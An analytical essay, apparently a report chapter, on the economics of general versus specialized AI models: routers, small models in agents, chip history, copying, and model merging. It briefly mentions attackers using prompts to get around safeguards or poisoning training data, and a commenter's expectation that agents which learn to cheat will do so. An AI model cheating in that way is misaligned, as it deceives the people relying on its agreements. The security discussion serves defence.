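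The check also determines how many mistakes reach the user. Suppose the small model gets 80 of 100 requests right. The check sends 30 requests to the large model, 15 that the small model got wrong and 15 that it got right, and the large model gets 27 of them right. The user receives 65 + 27 = 92 right answers. If the large model would also have gotten those 65 requests right, along with four of the five that the check missed, it would have scored 96 on its own.

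A router chooses a model before either one attempts the request. This avoids paying for failed attempts, so the average cost falls slightly, to (1 − *p*) × *c*<sub>small</sub> + *p* × *c*<sub>large</sub>, or $0.0037 plus the cost of the router. But the router has to predict from the request alone whether the small model will succeed.

Two early systems, FrugalGPT and RouteLLM, made these methods popular. FrugalGPT was a cascade, and RouteLLM was a router trained on people's preferences between answers. Researchers have since reported large savings. In one setting, the router in *LLMRank* (2025) came within 1.8 percent of the quality of a 2023 version of GPT-4 at almost a twelfth of the cost. That version of GPT-4 cost about 24 times as much to run as the cheapest model in the comparison, so there was a lot of room to save.

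*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routing methods on newer models and found smaller savings. Across 13 leading models and 10 sets of difficult tasks, GPT-5 was the best single model. The best router matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7 percent lower cost and, with a different setting, was up to 4 percent more accurate. FrugalGPT was among the methods that struggled to save money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7 percent lower than GPT-5, although it chose from a different set of models.

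Better routers may be hard to build. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods on five collections of questions and found that the top five differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average. One of the simplest methods came second. It finds the most similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them. Drexler proposed a similar approach in 2019, matching requests with services by comparing vectors.

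All the methods scored between 10.6 and 29.4 points below a perfect router, which would always choose a model that gets the question right if there is one. On one collection, the best methods got about 68 percent right and a perfect router would have got 83. Luck explains little of this gap, because the perfect router's score was still 82 when Lu and colleagues asked each model ten times and counted its majority result. Training eight of the routers on about ten times as much data, with larger networks and more thorough fine-tuning, added only 1.24 points on average.

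Lu and colleagues think the routers mostly learn which models are strong overall and very little about which one will succeed on a particular question. This is a problem for the forecast of many services, because users benefit from models' different strengths only if something can find the right model for each request. Routers seem able to match models to broad fields. When Li, Zhang and colleagues compared 20 small models, different ones led in mathematics, programming and logic, and the best routers did about as well as a fixed rule that assigned each set of tasks to its best model. But on questions that at most three of the 20 models could answer, two of the best routers were right less than a quarter of the time.

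### The router in ChatGPT

The largest public trial of routing began in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them based on how complex the conversation was, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had asked for more thought. Smaller versions of both models took over when users reached their usage limits.

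Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model. Fortune (2025) reported that many blamed the router for disappointing answers. Some suspected OpenAI of using it to send expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI soon let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes.

More people used the expensive reasoning models after GPT-5's router launched. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that the share of users who used them rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent on the free plan, and from 7 to 24 percent on the Plus plan. It also cites a source who told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, probably because many of them disliked waiting. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for users on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan, and gave them the fast model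 by default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to the company's expenses.

Since then, much of the routing has depended on the customer's plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 7, 2026 list GPT-6 Luna for the free and Go plans and GPT-6 Sol for the more expensive ones, whose users can get GPT-6 Astra by choosing the "Pro" reasoning option. This is a simple way to control costs, but a free user's hardest questions go to the same model as the easiest ones.

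OpenAI's router chose between general models that differed mainly in speed, cost and how long they reasoned, not in field of expertise. A single model can also vary how long it reasons. Willison notes in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* that the next version, GPT-5.1 Instant, could determine when to reason before answering. OpenAI had already said in the GPT-5 system card that it planned to combine the functions of the separate models in one. To the extent that this works, it can make easy questions cheaper to answer without a second set of weights.

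### Small models in agents

The case for small models is stronger when the user is a program. An AI agent may call a language model dozens of times during one job, for example to choose a tool, fill in its settings or summarize a result. Belcak and colleagues, from the chip maker Nvidia, argue that most of these calls are repetitive and need only a small part of what a large model can do. They would use small models by default and large ones only for general reasoning or open conversation. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends keeping large models for the hardest cases, such as combining information from very long documents.

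A small model can even be more reliable at this kind of work. Software that receives a model's output often accepts only one exact format, and a model fine-tuned on that format is less likely to produce another. Belcak and colleagues cite xLAM-2-8B, a model with 8 billion weights that was better at calling tools than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, two leading general models of 2024.

They also discuss the objection that large models will always understand language better than small ones of the same generation. They answer mainly that developers can fine-tune a small model for its task, and that agents break complex problems into parts so simple that deep understanding hardly matters. But something still has to break up the problem. In one of their designs, a large model does this and calls smaller ones. In the other, programmers write the sequence of steps in advance, which works for routine jobs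 but not for the unfamiliar ones that Ngo had in mind in 2019.

The paper acknowledges that most agents in 2025 still sent everything to one large general model. It attributes this to the money already invested in running large models centrally, tests that reward general ability, and a lack of publicity for small models. These reasons are plausible, but the break-even formula suggests that many agents may also not make enough calls of any one kind to justify a specialized model.

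### Small models that are still general

Most of the small models that Belcak and colleagues list are generalists. Microsoft's Phi-2, for example, has 2.7 billion weights, scored about as well as models with 30 billion on tests of common sense and programming, and ran about 15 times as fast. Such a model is weaker than a large one of the same generation but not much narrower, so its success is a reason to use cheap models, but not to specialize them.

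OpenAI also sells its small models this way. Its *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-4.1 mini as an improvement in "overall intelligence", and later name GPT-5.4 mini as the fallback when paying customers reach their limit on the full model. The mini model has to be general too, because it must take over any conversation started with the full model.

According to the same notes, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, in September 2025 and a smaller, cheaper version two months later. In March 2026 it launched GPT-5.4, a general model that included the programming abilities of the latest Codex model. OpenAI therefore went back to a general model for programming, one of the most popular uses of AI, within about six months. It still offers a specialized model called GPT-Rosalind to approved life-science laboratories.

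A company that wants to save money should therefore compare a specialist with the cheapest general model that can do the job. If a small general model costs $0.0025 per request, the specialist in the earlier example saves only $0.0015 per request and needs 33 million requests, rather than 5.6 million, to pay for itself.

### Falling prices and idle chips

Small general models are also improving fast. Belcak and colleagues report that SmolLM2, a family of models with at most 1.7 billion weights, matches models with 70 billion from two years earlier. If so, the number of weights needed for a given level of ability fell about fortyfold in two years, and the cost of running a model at that level should have fallen by a similar factor.

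Falling prices make specialists harder to justify, even if specialists get cheaper at the same rate. If both running costs in the original example fall to a tenth, the specialist is still ten times cheaper, but it now saves $0.0009 per request, so recovering the $50,000 building cost takes about 56 million requests. Only a lower building cost or more requests can make up for this. Both are possible, since better base models need less fine-tuning and cheaper answers may lead companies to ask for many more of them.

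Another advantage of large shared models is that they keep their hardware busy. A company that runs its own specialist pays for the chip whether or not anyone is using it. Suppose the chip costs $3 an hour and can handle 3,000 requests an hour. At full capacity, each request costs $0.001, as in the example. With only 300 requests an hour, each costs $0.01, the same as with the large model. If the company reserves the chip for a year, the specialist needs about 7.6 million requests in that year to recover its building cost.

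A provider with thousands of customers can share hardware among them, since some are busy when others are quiet. It can also process requests in batches. The chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and one reading can serve every request in the batch.

Belcak and colleagues concede that hardware for a specialist model is harder to keep fully used, and that companies often overlook the cost of setting it up and employing people to maintain it. They hope better scheduling software will help, but write that "the jury is still out". Sharing hardware also has less of an advantage when models run on a customer's own laptop or phone, because the customer has already paid for the chip.

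### Auditing, security and specification

Some buyers may want a narrow system even if it costs more. El-Mhamdi and colleagues favor specialized systems because they are easier to check and protect. They cite SHA-256, a standard function that computes a short fingerprint of a file. It does only one thing, so experts have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and almost all complex software now relies on it.

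They also recommend giving each part of a system only the access it needs. A model that sorts invoices doesn't need the internet or a webcam, and without them an attacker who takes control of it can do only limited damage. A company can restrict a general model in the same way through its scaffold, but it may still be able to write malicious code or a convincing fraudulent email, and an attacker might get it to do so in the output it is allowed to produce. An invoice sorter that never learned these skills can't be misused in this way.

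According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, more weights make it easier for malicious training data to influence a model unnoticed, and longer inputs give attackers more room for prompts that get around its safeguards. General models also learn from large, mixed collections of web pages, in which private or malicious material is hard to find. A small general model avoids only some of these problems, so security and privacy are better arguments for narrow models than cost is.

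El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect the greatest benefit of specialization to be a precise specification, a statement of what a system should do that others can test it against. They admit that this is often unachievable. A complete specification of good translation might take more than a million lines of code, and people disagree about what good content moderation would be. A model that only translates is still easier to test than one that does everything, but nobody can prove that its translations are correct.

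Their definition of a specialized system also limits what the argument implies about the number of models. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks, however complex it is inside. A website that only sorts invoices is therefore specialized, even if a frontier model does the sorting. A buyer who wants a narrow product with clear documentation and limited access could choose this kind of website, and thousands of these products could run on the same weights.

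## The comparison with the general-purpose computer

If thousands of narrow products ran on a few general models, AI would look a lot like computing. Early electronic devices such as radios had circuits for only one job. ENIAC, an American computer of 1946, could in theory do any calculation, but it mostly calculated artillery tables, and its operators had to rewire it by hand for anything else. Later computers stored their instructions in memory, so people could give them a new job just by changing the program.

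*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) describes how the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel in 1969 for a calculator chip. Intel built a processor that could run any program, including one that made it work as a calculator, rather than a chip that could only be a calculator. After that, most of the variety in computing was in software. If AI develops in the same way, a few general models would do the work of many specialists, and the specialized part would be the instructions, tools and data that each application adds.

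### What universality guarantees

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained why one computer can replace many machines. His explanation applies to any machine that moves in steps between distinct states, such as a wheel that turns a third of the way round each second unless a lever stops it. A table can list what the machine does next in each state. A computer that stores this table can imitate the machine, and with a different table it can imitate a different machine. Trinity College Dublin's *Universal Turing machines* compares the imitating machine to hardware and the imitated one to software.

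Turing concluded that, "considerations of speed apart, it is unnecessary to design various new machines" for different computing jobs. One computer can do them all if it has enough memory and someone programs it for each job. But the exception for speed is important. Turing estimated that the mechanical universal computer Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s would have been about 100 times slower than the computer at Manchester, which was slow even for 1950.

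*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) proves that language models of several designs are universal too, assuming unlimited memory outside the model. The researchers used a simple universal machine with 1,857 rules, each of which turns two symbols into one or two new ones. With the right prompt, Meta's Llama 4 carried out every rule correctly. Networks with random weights could too, once the researchers had found a suitable code for the symbols. They conclude that training makes a language model easier to program, but not more universal.

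This is an extremely inefficient way to compute. The version of Llama 4 in the experiment uses about 17 billion weights per token, so applying one rule takes at least 34 billion operations, while an ordinary program could look up the answer in a table. Universality also can't explain why general models beat specialist ones, because BloombergGPT was presumably as universal as GPT-4 and still lost on most of the tasks both were tested on.

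El-Mhamdi and colleagues use the same theory to make a point in favour of specialization. Any computation consists of simple, fixed operations, so any general capability is a combination of very specialized ones. But a system made of specialized parts can still be a single system, as with Drexler's translation network.

### Why specialized chips came back

Thompson and Spanuth attribute the long success of general-purpose chips mainly to economics. Sales paid for better chips, which attracted more buyers, whose purchases funded the next improvement. By one estimate, processors became about 400,000 times faster between 1971 and 2016.

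Electric motors could also have become general-purpose. In 1917 a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income. The Hamilton-Beach Company sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could power several appliances. But motors did not become both cheap and powerful, so manufacturers put a different motor in each appliance. Thompson and Spanuth think computers stayed general-purpose because their performance per dollar improved much faster than that of motors.

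A general-purpose chip is a compromise between many kinds of calculation. Thompson and Spanuth compare one with a graphics processing unit (GPU), a more specialized chip that also suits neural networks. The GPU could do 3,584 calculations at once, compared with 28 for the general-purpose chip, but it ran at about a third of the speed. GPUs are much faster when a job splits into many parallel calculations and slower when it doesn't.

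Designing a specialized chip is expensive, so the chip has to outperform general chips for long enough to recover the cost. The performance per dollar of general chips rose by 48 percent a year between 2000 and 2004. At that rate, a specialized chip that starts with ten times the performance per dollar loses its lead in about six years. Between 2008 and 2013 the rate was only 8 percent, so the same lead would last about 30 years.

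To find the break-even point, Thompson and Spanuth compare a specialized chip with the series of general chips that a buyer could get for the same money over *T* years. If general chips improve at a yearly rate *λ*, the two options are equally good when the specialized chip's initial speed advantage is

*S* = ((1 + *λ*)<sup>T</sup> − 1) / (*T* × ln(1 + *λ*))

The right-hand side is the average performance of the general chips over the whole period, compared with the first one. Producing more specialized chips spreads the design cost further, which makes each chip cheaper and *T* shorter. With a fixed cost of $30 million, Thompson and Spanuth estimate that a company would need to produce at least this many:

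| Initial speed advantage | General chips improve 48% a year | General chips improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

Some of these figures rest on unrealistic assumptions. If a company makes only 15,000 specialized chips, each one costs $2,050, including its share of the design. A general chip costs about $100 in the model and lasts four years, so the same money would buy enough general chips to last 82 years. Nobody would use a specialized chip for that long. The exact thresholds are therefore doubtful, but a lead still lasts longer when the competition improves slowly.

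Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a chip that can only run neural networks, shows how large a specialized chip's lead can be. In 2013 Google predicted that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data-centre capacity. It designed its own chip instead, at an estimated cost of tens of millions of dollars, and claimed a gain equal to seven years of normal progress.

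Specialized chips have mostly supplemented general-purpose ones rather than replaced them. The published version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* notes that specialized chips often need a general-purpose processor to control them. Similarly, a general-purpose AI model can call a specialized one such as AlphaFold.

### A specialist model and a falling price

The same reasoning applies to the company that spends $50,000 on a specialist model to cut the cost of a request from $0.01 to $0.001. With 10,000 requests a day and constant prices, it recovers its money in about 18 months. Now suppose better general models halve the price of a general-model request at the end of each year, while the specialist's running cost stays the same.

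| Year | General model, per request | Saving per request | Saving in the year | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.01 | $0.009 | $32,850 | $32,850 |
| 2 | $0.005 | $0.004 | $14,600 | $47,450 |
| 3 | $0.0025 | $0.0015 | $5,475 | $52,925 |
| 4 | $0.00125 | $0.00025 | $913 | $53,838 |
| 5 | $0.000625 | none | none | $53,838 |

The company now needs about two and a half years to recover its $50,000, and it never gains more than about $3,800 beyond that. If prices had stayed constant, it would have saved $131,400 in the first four years.

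The next table shows the result for other rates of price decline. The last column gives the smallest workload at which the specialist pays for itself.

| Yearly fall in the general model's price | Years in which the specialist is cheaper | Total saved at 10,000 requests a day | Requests per day needed to recover $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2 | about $38,000 | about 13,000 |
| 50% | 4 | about $54,000 | about 9,300 |
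| 20% | 11 | about $127,000 | about 3,900 |

Falling prices matter much less to a company with a very large workload. At 100,000 requests a day, the specialist would save about $538,000 in total even if the general model's price halved every year.

The example somewhat understates the case for the specialist model, since cheaper chips would reduce its running costs too. The company could also fine-tune a newer base model on the data it has already prepared, which should cost much less than the first $50,000. Nobody can redesign a chip after making it, so fast progress in general-purpose systems should displace fewer specialist models than it did specialized chips.

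### If progress in general models slows

On this reasoning, slower progress would lead to more specialist models, starting with large, stable workloads, where specialization helps most. Thompson and Spanuth argue that such a shift can reinforce itself. As users leave for specialized chips, sales of general-purpose ones fund less research, so progress slows further and more users leave. Developers of general models would face the same problem if their biggest customers switched to specialist models.

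But progress on price and ability may not slow at the same time. If general models stopped getting smarter but kept getting cheaper, a specialist that only saves money would still lose its advantage quickly, while one that is more accurate could keep its advantage for years.

Some users would still choose general models. In computing, Thompson and Spanuth expect people to stay with general-purpose chips if their calculations gain little from a specialized design, are too rare, or change too quickly. Many small users may together have enough demand for a specialized chip but struggle to organize a joint purchase. Cloud companies can help by paying for the chip and renting it out, and an AI provider could do the same with a model for small hospitals.

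Thompson and Spanuth assume that rewriting a line of code for a different chip costs $11, which comes to about $500 million for all of Microsoft Office. This cost discourages users from leaving general-purpose chips and also from returning to them. Many AI models take instructions in ordinary language, so replacing one with another often requires less rewriting. A shift towards specialist models might therefore be easier to reverse than a shift towards specialized chips.

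### Models that write their own applications

Turing's universal computer needs a person to program it for each new job. General models increasingly do this programming themselves. In OpenAI's protein experiment, for instance, GPT-6.2 wrote the code that generated the proteins' shapes.

Better general models make specialist models cheaper to build. If a general model could prepare the data and test the result, and this cut the cost from $50,000 to $5,000, about 930 requests a day would recover it, even if the price of general models halved every year. The comparison with computers leaves out this effect, because a better general chip does not make specialized chips ten times cheaper to design.

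On the other hand, a general model can make a specialized one unnecessary. If a company needs to extract the date from a million identical forms, the model can write a short program that costs almost nothing to run. The program is a specialized application, but not another AI system in any useful sense. The model can also write itself new instructions for a job too varied for ordinary code, which adds an application but no new set of weights.

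### Which layer to count

A few kinds of processor and operating system support a huge number of computer applications, so the comparison predicts few AI systems or many, depending on whether one counts the processors and operating systems or the applications that run on them.

| Layer in computing | Closest counterpart in AI | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Processors and operating systems | Base models | Few |
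| Applications | Products with their own instructions, tools or fine-tuned weights | Many |
| Programs running at a given moment | Running copies | Very many |

The match is inexact, especially for fine-tuned models, which may differ from their base model a little or a lot. Even a single model can be hard to count. MOMENT, a model for data that change over time, can classify such data, forecast them and detect anomalies. *FMplex* (2026) points out that a model like this can serve several tasks even if its operator runs a separate instance for each one, so MOMENT running as three instances could count as one system or three.

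Operating systems also took decades to become general. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) traces the process from the time-sharing systems of the 1960s to the software of the 1990s that let one operating system run on different hardware. It forecasts a similar development in AI, ending in one general system that coordinates agents in fields from farming to space navigation. Even if that forecast is right, there would still be many agents for that system to coordinate.

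The right layer to count depends on why the number matters. Lineages are the right unit for faults that spread from a base model to everything built on it, as a flaw in an operating system affects all the computers that run it. Applications matter more for what AI systems can do in the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a model, which only generates outputs, from an agent that can act on them and from a deployed service with its own infrastructure and permissions. Autonomy, memory and access to resources depend on how someone deploys the model, so two agents with identical weights can have different powers and work for rival companies.

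Neither count shows who owns the systems. Chip designs became more varied while chip manufacturing became more concentrated. Thompson and Spanuth report that the number of companies able to make the most advanced chips fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to 4 by 2014–2016, probably because new factories had become so expensive. Thousands of specialized AI products, each with a different owner, could likewise depend on the three or four companies that can afford to train the base models.

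## What copying and merging do to the case for specialists

A company that owns a base model can copy it, with all its skills, for the price of the chips that run the copy, while an employer can't copy a worker. The table lists four limits that make specializing worthwhile for people and how far each applies to an AI model.

| Human limit | Why it makes people specialize | How far it applies to an AI model |
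|---|---|---|
| Learning is slow | Each new skill takes time that a person could spend working | Training is expensive too, but the developer pays once for all copies |
| Careers are short | A second profession may never repay its cost | Weights don't age, though newer models soon replace them |
| Nobody can copy a skill into another person | Every surgeon has to train from the beginning | Copying the weights copies every skill in them |
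| People do one job at a time | A second skill mostly sits idle | Different copies can use different skills at once if there are enough chips |

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) builds this difference into an economic model. Its example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coders and writers each earn 4.15 times the cost of running one AI copy, partly because there are so few of them. Firms then gain access to unlimited copies of an AI that is about as capable as the average worker. All fourteen people keep their jobs, but the extra output lowers prices, and the coders' and writers' wages fall to 2.90 times the cost of running a copy. The owner of a specialist AI system would face similar pressure if other firms could copy the system's weights.

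### Two copies of A

In the example of systems A and B, A can produce 10 proofs or 10 translations in a computer-hour, and B can produce 2 proofs or 6 translations. If both computers run A, each copy gives up one translation per proof, so neither has a comparative advantage and Ricardo's gains from trade disappear. But total output is higher than it was when A traded with B.

| What the two computers run | Proofs | Translations |
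|---|---|---|
| A and B, without trade | 8 | 6 |
| A and B, with trade | 10 | 6 |
| A and A | 10 | 10 |

If the owners want only 6 translations, the two copies of A can make 14 proofs instead. B's owner should therefore try to rent a copy of A. With trade, A's owner got 8.5 proofs and B's owner got 1.5, and each got 3 translations. With a copy of A on each computer, each owner can make 7 proofs and 3 translations. If B's owner pays A's owner between 1.5 and 5.5 proofs an hour in rent, both end up with more proofs than they got through trade, and the same number of translations.

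Comparative advantage protects B only while nobody can run A on B's computer. The computer may have too little memory, for example, or A's owner may refuse to share the weights. Ricardo's argument likewise depended on English labour and capital staying in England.

People have more lasting protection than B, since nobody can run A on a human brain. Imas and colleagues find that their coders and writers can keep their jobs even when AI is better at everything, if they accept low enough wages. They limit this result to AI that has only just become better at everything. In another version of the example, people won't work for less than it costs to run an AI copy, and all twelve lose their jobs at once when the copies become good enough at working together.

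When hardware can run any model, the choice of model depends on how much each produces per computer-hour. Suppose a third system, C, can produce 15 translations in an hour but no proofs. One computer running A and one running C make 10 proofs and 15 translations, which is better than two copies of A can do. C is worth running because it is better than A at translation, whereas B is not better than A at anything. A small specialist can also be worth running if it needs far fewer chips for a task than a general model does.

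Copying also doesn't remove the gain from combining different skills. Imas and colleagues give the example of a coder with a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer with the reverse. They measure a firm's competence as 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*), where *a* and *b* are its workers' average skills at the two tasks. A coder or writer working alone scores 1.8, but a firm with one of each averages 5 at both tasks and scores 5. A model with a skill of 3 at both scores 3, and so does a firm with a thousand copies of it. To do better, the firm could run copies of two different specialist models or find one model that is good at both tasks.

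Copying can make skills plentiful, but the chips needed to run the copies remain scarce. The research institute Epoch AI thinks a shortage of computing power is likely soon if current trends continue, especially for AI agents that work with long texts. It expects this to raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper ones. That would be a reason to keep a weaker model for undemanding work, as in Matsui and Postlewaite's car workshop, but the weaker model could still be general.

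### Krier's case for many systems

Séb Krier, who leads AGI policy at Google DeepMind, doubts that one model will do everything. In a 2025 post reproduced in New Savanna's *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025), he compares AI to markets and bureaucracies, which process more information than any person can. He argues that what customers want and can afford will shape AI as much as research does, so he expects many specialized systems, models of different sizes and separate products. He credits Drexler with anticipating much of this.

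Krier gave more detailed reasons in *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, an interview with the economists Benzell and Fradkin. Like Hayek, he thinks much useful knowledge is local and unwritten, so a single giant model could not guess what every business needs. A scaffold built close to the customer can account for private data, permissions, legal liability and personal preferences. He sees this as a division of labour between the model and the software around it. He also expects larger models to become more expensive and perhaps to bring smaller improvements, which would make using their abilities efficiently more worthwhile.

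Fradkin objected that most people who use agents with scaffolds seem to rely on just two, Claude Code and Codex. Krier answered that most companies and legal departments probably don't use those two, and that these products call other agents and outside tools. He also said he was "definitely not sure" that scaffolds would remain important.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which Krier wrote with four others, takes the idea further by suggesting that general ability may first appear in a group of agents that each lack it. For example, several agents with complementary skills might produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. Some of these differences in skill could come from the agents' scaffolds.

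Most of these reasons support many products and many running copies. Copies of one model can have different scaffolds and private data, so only the argument about cost clearly requires several sets of weights.

### Gietelink Oldenziel's case for one

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel disputes Krier's view in *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, a LessWrong essay. He argues that markets and firms are workarounds for human limits. People specialize and cooperate because they can't fit all knowledge into one head, live long enough to master everything or directly pass on what their brains have learned. AI systems could copy, split and merge, so he asks "why would they remain separate enough to need trade?"

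He applies the same reasoning to economic institutions. Prices exist because information about wants and production is scattered and hidden, and contracts exist because people can't check each other's commitments. A unified intelligence that could see all its parts and direct them perfectly would need neither. He compares it to a brain, whose two halves coordinate without paying each other.

Krier wrote that most of the value of AI would come from products rather than models. Gietelink Oldenziel replies that designing products and scaffolds is a skill that a general AI can learn, as people do. He also appeals to Sutton's bitter lesson, writing that companies keep announcing specialized systems that beat the leading models in medicine or law, and that within months a new general model overtakes them. He claims that the leading models are the best at almost every task, with minor exceptions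 such as Go. That claim fits the finance and medical results, but protein-structure prediction and weather forecasting are larger exceptions than he allows.

The argument is strongest for a company that runs many copies for its own purposes, and weaker when copies work for different people. If one copy represents the buyer of a house and another the seller, they still have to negotiate a price even though they have identical weights, because their clients want different things. This kind of trade can continue without any specialization.

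Commenters raised the problem of trust. One expected that AI agents that learn to cheat would do so whenever they could, however general they are, so contracts would still be much needed. Another compared borrowed weights to borrowed software, which takes effort to integrate and may contain something harmful. Several also doubted the comparison in the title, suspecting that parts of the brain do something like trading.

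### What a copy knows about its job

The longest discussion under the essay was about context, meaning the instructions, files and earlier messages that a model works from. One commenter argued that a model always needs context to do useful work, so giving it the context for one job already makes it a specialist. Others pointed out that copies can share context only until the receiving copy's context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, is full.

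Gietelink Oldenziel replied that a summary is usually enough. People become competent at most jobs within six months to three years, and some of that time goes into general professional skills that the AI would already have. The rest, such as learning who the customers are and what they want, is probably small. He thought one system could hold the context for many jobs and switch between them. One commenter accepted that a model might learn any job quickly but doubted that it could hold them all at once, expecting the number of important new contexts to always grow at least as fast as the model's capacity for them.

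Even when a copy can switch between clients, switching can take a lot of computation. Suppose a copy has to read 500,000 tokens of a client's files before it can work for that client, and each job adds 5,000 tokens. If it alternates between a bank and a hospital and rereads the files each time, it processes 505,000 tokens per job. If it does 100 bank jobs in a row, the average is 10,000. This is one of the savings Smith saw in the pin workshop. Providers can reduce the rereading by storing the processed files. Any remaining saving is a reason to keep some copies on one client's work for a while, but their weights can stay identical.

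Privacy creates a more lasting difference. A bank may refuse to show its files to a copy that works for a competitor, and that copy then can't do the bank's work at all. Any resulting bargaining power belongs to whoever controls the data, since the bank could switch to another model and keep its files.

Within one company, copies of an AI system can share far more with each other than human coworkers can. Imas and colleagues note that copies can pass on whole documents, half-finished calculations and full context windows without summarizing them, although teams of AI agents still coordinate badly in practice.

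### Combining what two versions have learned

Copying a file is enough to share a skill if the receiving system has no skills worth keeping. If one version of a model has learned mathematics and another has learned medicine, replacing either with the other loses a skill. Model merging is an attempt to keep both skills by combining the two sets of weights without further training.

The simplest methods start from the weights of the base model, θ<sub>0</sub>. For each fine-tuned version, a program subtracts θ<sub>0</sub> from that version's weights to find what fine-tuning changed. The result, *v*, is called a task vector. In task arithmetic, the program multiplies each task vector by a number α and adds the results to the base model:

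θ = θ<sub>0</sub> + α<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + … + α<sub>k</sub>*v*<sub>k</sub>

If there are *k* versions and every α is 1/*k*, the merged weights are the average of the versions' weights. The table shows this for three weights, with made-up values.

| | Base model | Mathematics version | Medical version | Average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
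| Weight 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Weight 3 | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.17 | −0.20 |

Averaging weakens both skills here. The two versions moved weight 1 in opposite directions, so their changes partly cancel. Only the medical version changed weight 2, and the average keeps half of that change.

TIES tries to reduce such interference. It discards the smallest changes, such as those to weight 3. For each weight, it adds up the remaining changes to see whether the total is positive or negative, then averages only the changes with that sign. Another method, DARE, discards changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it keeps a fifth of the changes, it multiplies those by five. Either method may discard changes that matter.

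These methods need versions with a common base, because two networks trained separately can store the same skill in different places. Suppose one network's first unit responds to numbers and its second to questions, while another network has the reverse arrangement. Averaging their weights gives two units that each respond partly to numbers and partly to questions. Merging can therefore reduce the number of separate sets of weights within a lineage, but it does not readily combine different lineages.

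### How many skills merge

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested how the results change as the number of merged versions grows. They took general models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and fine-tuned nine specialists from each. Five specialized in branches of mathematics, three in sciences and one in programming. The team then merged different combinations, producing 10,866 models in all, and measured how badly each predicted the next token in texts it had not seen. The average error closely followed the formula

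error = *L* + *A* / (*k* + *b*)

where *k* is the number of merged specialists, *L* is the error that remains however many specialists one adds, and *A* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. If *b* is close to zero, adding a second specialist halves the part of the error that merging can remove, while going from eight to nine removes only a ninth of what is left. In the experiments, six specialists typically brought 90 percent of the improvement that all nine did.

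Merging worked better with larger base models. With all nine specialists merged, the average error was 0.739 for the model with 0.5 billion weights and 0.430 for the one with 32 billion. At 32 billion weights, the choice of merging method mattered little. Once eight specialists were merged, the four methods tested differed by about 2 percent or less.

Merging came close to the results of fine-tuning one model on all the fields together. The merging itself took almost no computation, but someone still has to train the specialists first. The improvement was measured against a single specialist's average result, which included fields it had not been trained on. A merged model can therefore beat that average and still be worse at algebra than the algebra specialist.

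Simple averaging of nine specialists shrinks each one's changes to a ninth of their size. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to averaging, which cancels out the differences between specialists and leaves the changes they share. This should help most when the fields overlap, as five branches of mathematics do. They also tried 16 specialists, adding fields such as Japanese, Korean and medicine, and the formula still fitted. But scores on practical tests rose quickly up to about three specialists and then levelled off. These results support the idea that related models can share skills with little compute, but they fall well short of Gietelink Oldenziel's prediction that a system could acquire years of experience in milliseconds.

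### Copies that keep learning

Most models' weights stop changing when their developers release them. With continual learning, a system would keep improving through its work, as a new employee does. Krier named the lack of continual learning as one of the main gaps between current systems and AGI, and Sutton also considers continual learning essential. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so agents have to keep updating what they have learned. They have founded a company to build such agents.

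Continual learning could make identical copies different again. Suppose one copy of A spends a year on proofs and another spends it on translations, and each doubles its speed at its own task. Becker and Murphy's workers develop comparative advantages in much the same way. The table shows what the two copies can make in an hour, depending on how well they can share what they learned. The merged case assumes that half of each improvement survives merging.

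| What happens to the learning | What one copy can make | What the pair can make |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 10 proofs or 10 translations | 10 proofs and 10 translations |
| The copies stay separate | 20 of one or 10 of the other | 20 proofs and 20 translations |
| A program merges their weights | 15 proofs or 15 translations | 15 proofs and 15 translations |
| One model learns everything both learned | 20 proofs or 20 translations | 20 proofs and 20 translations |

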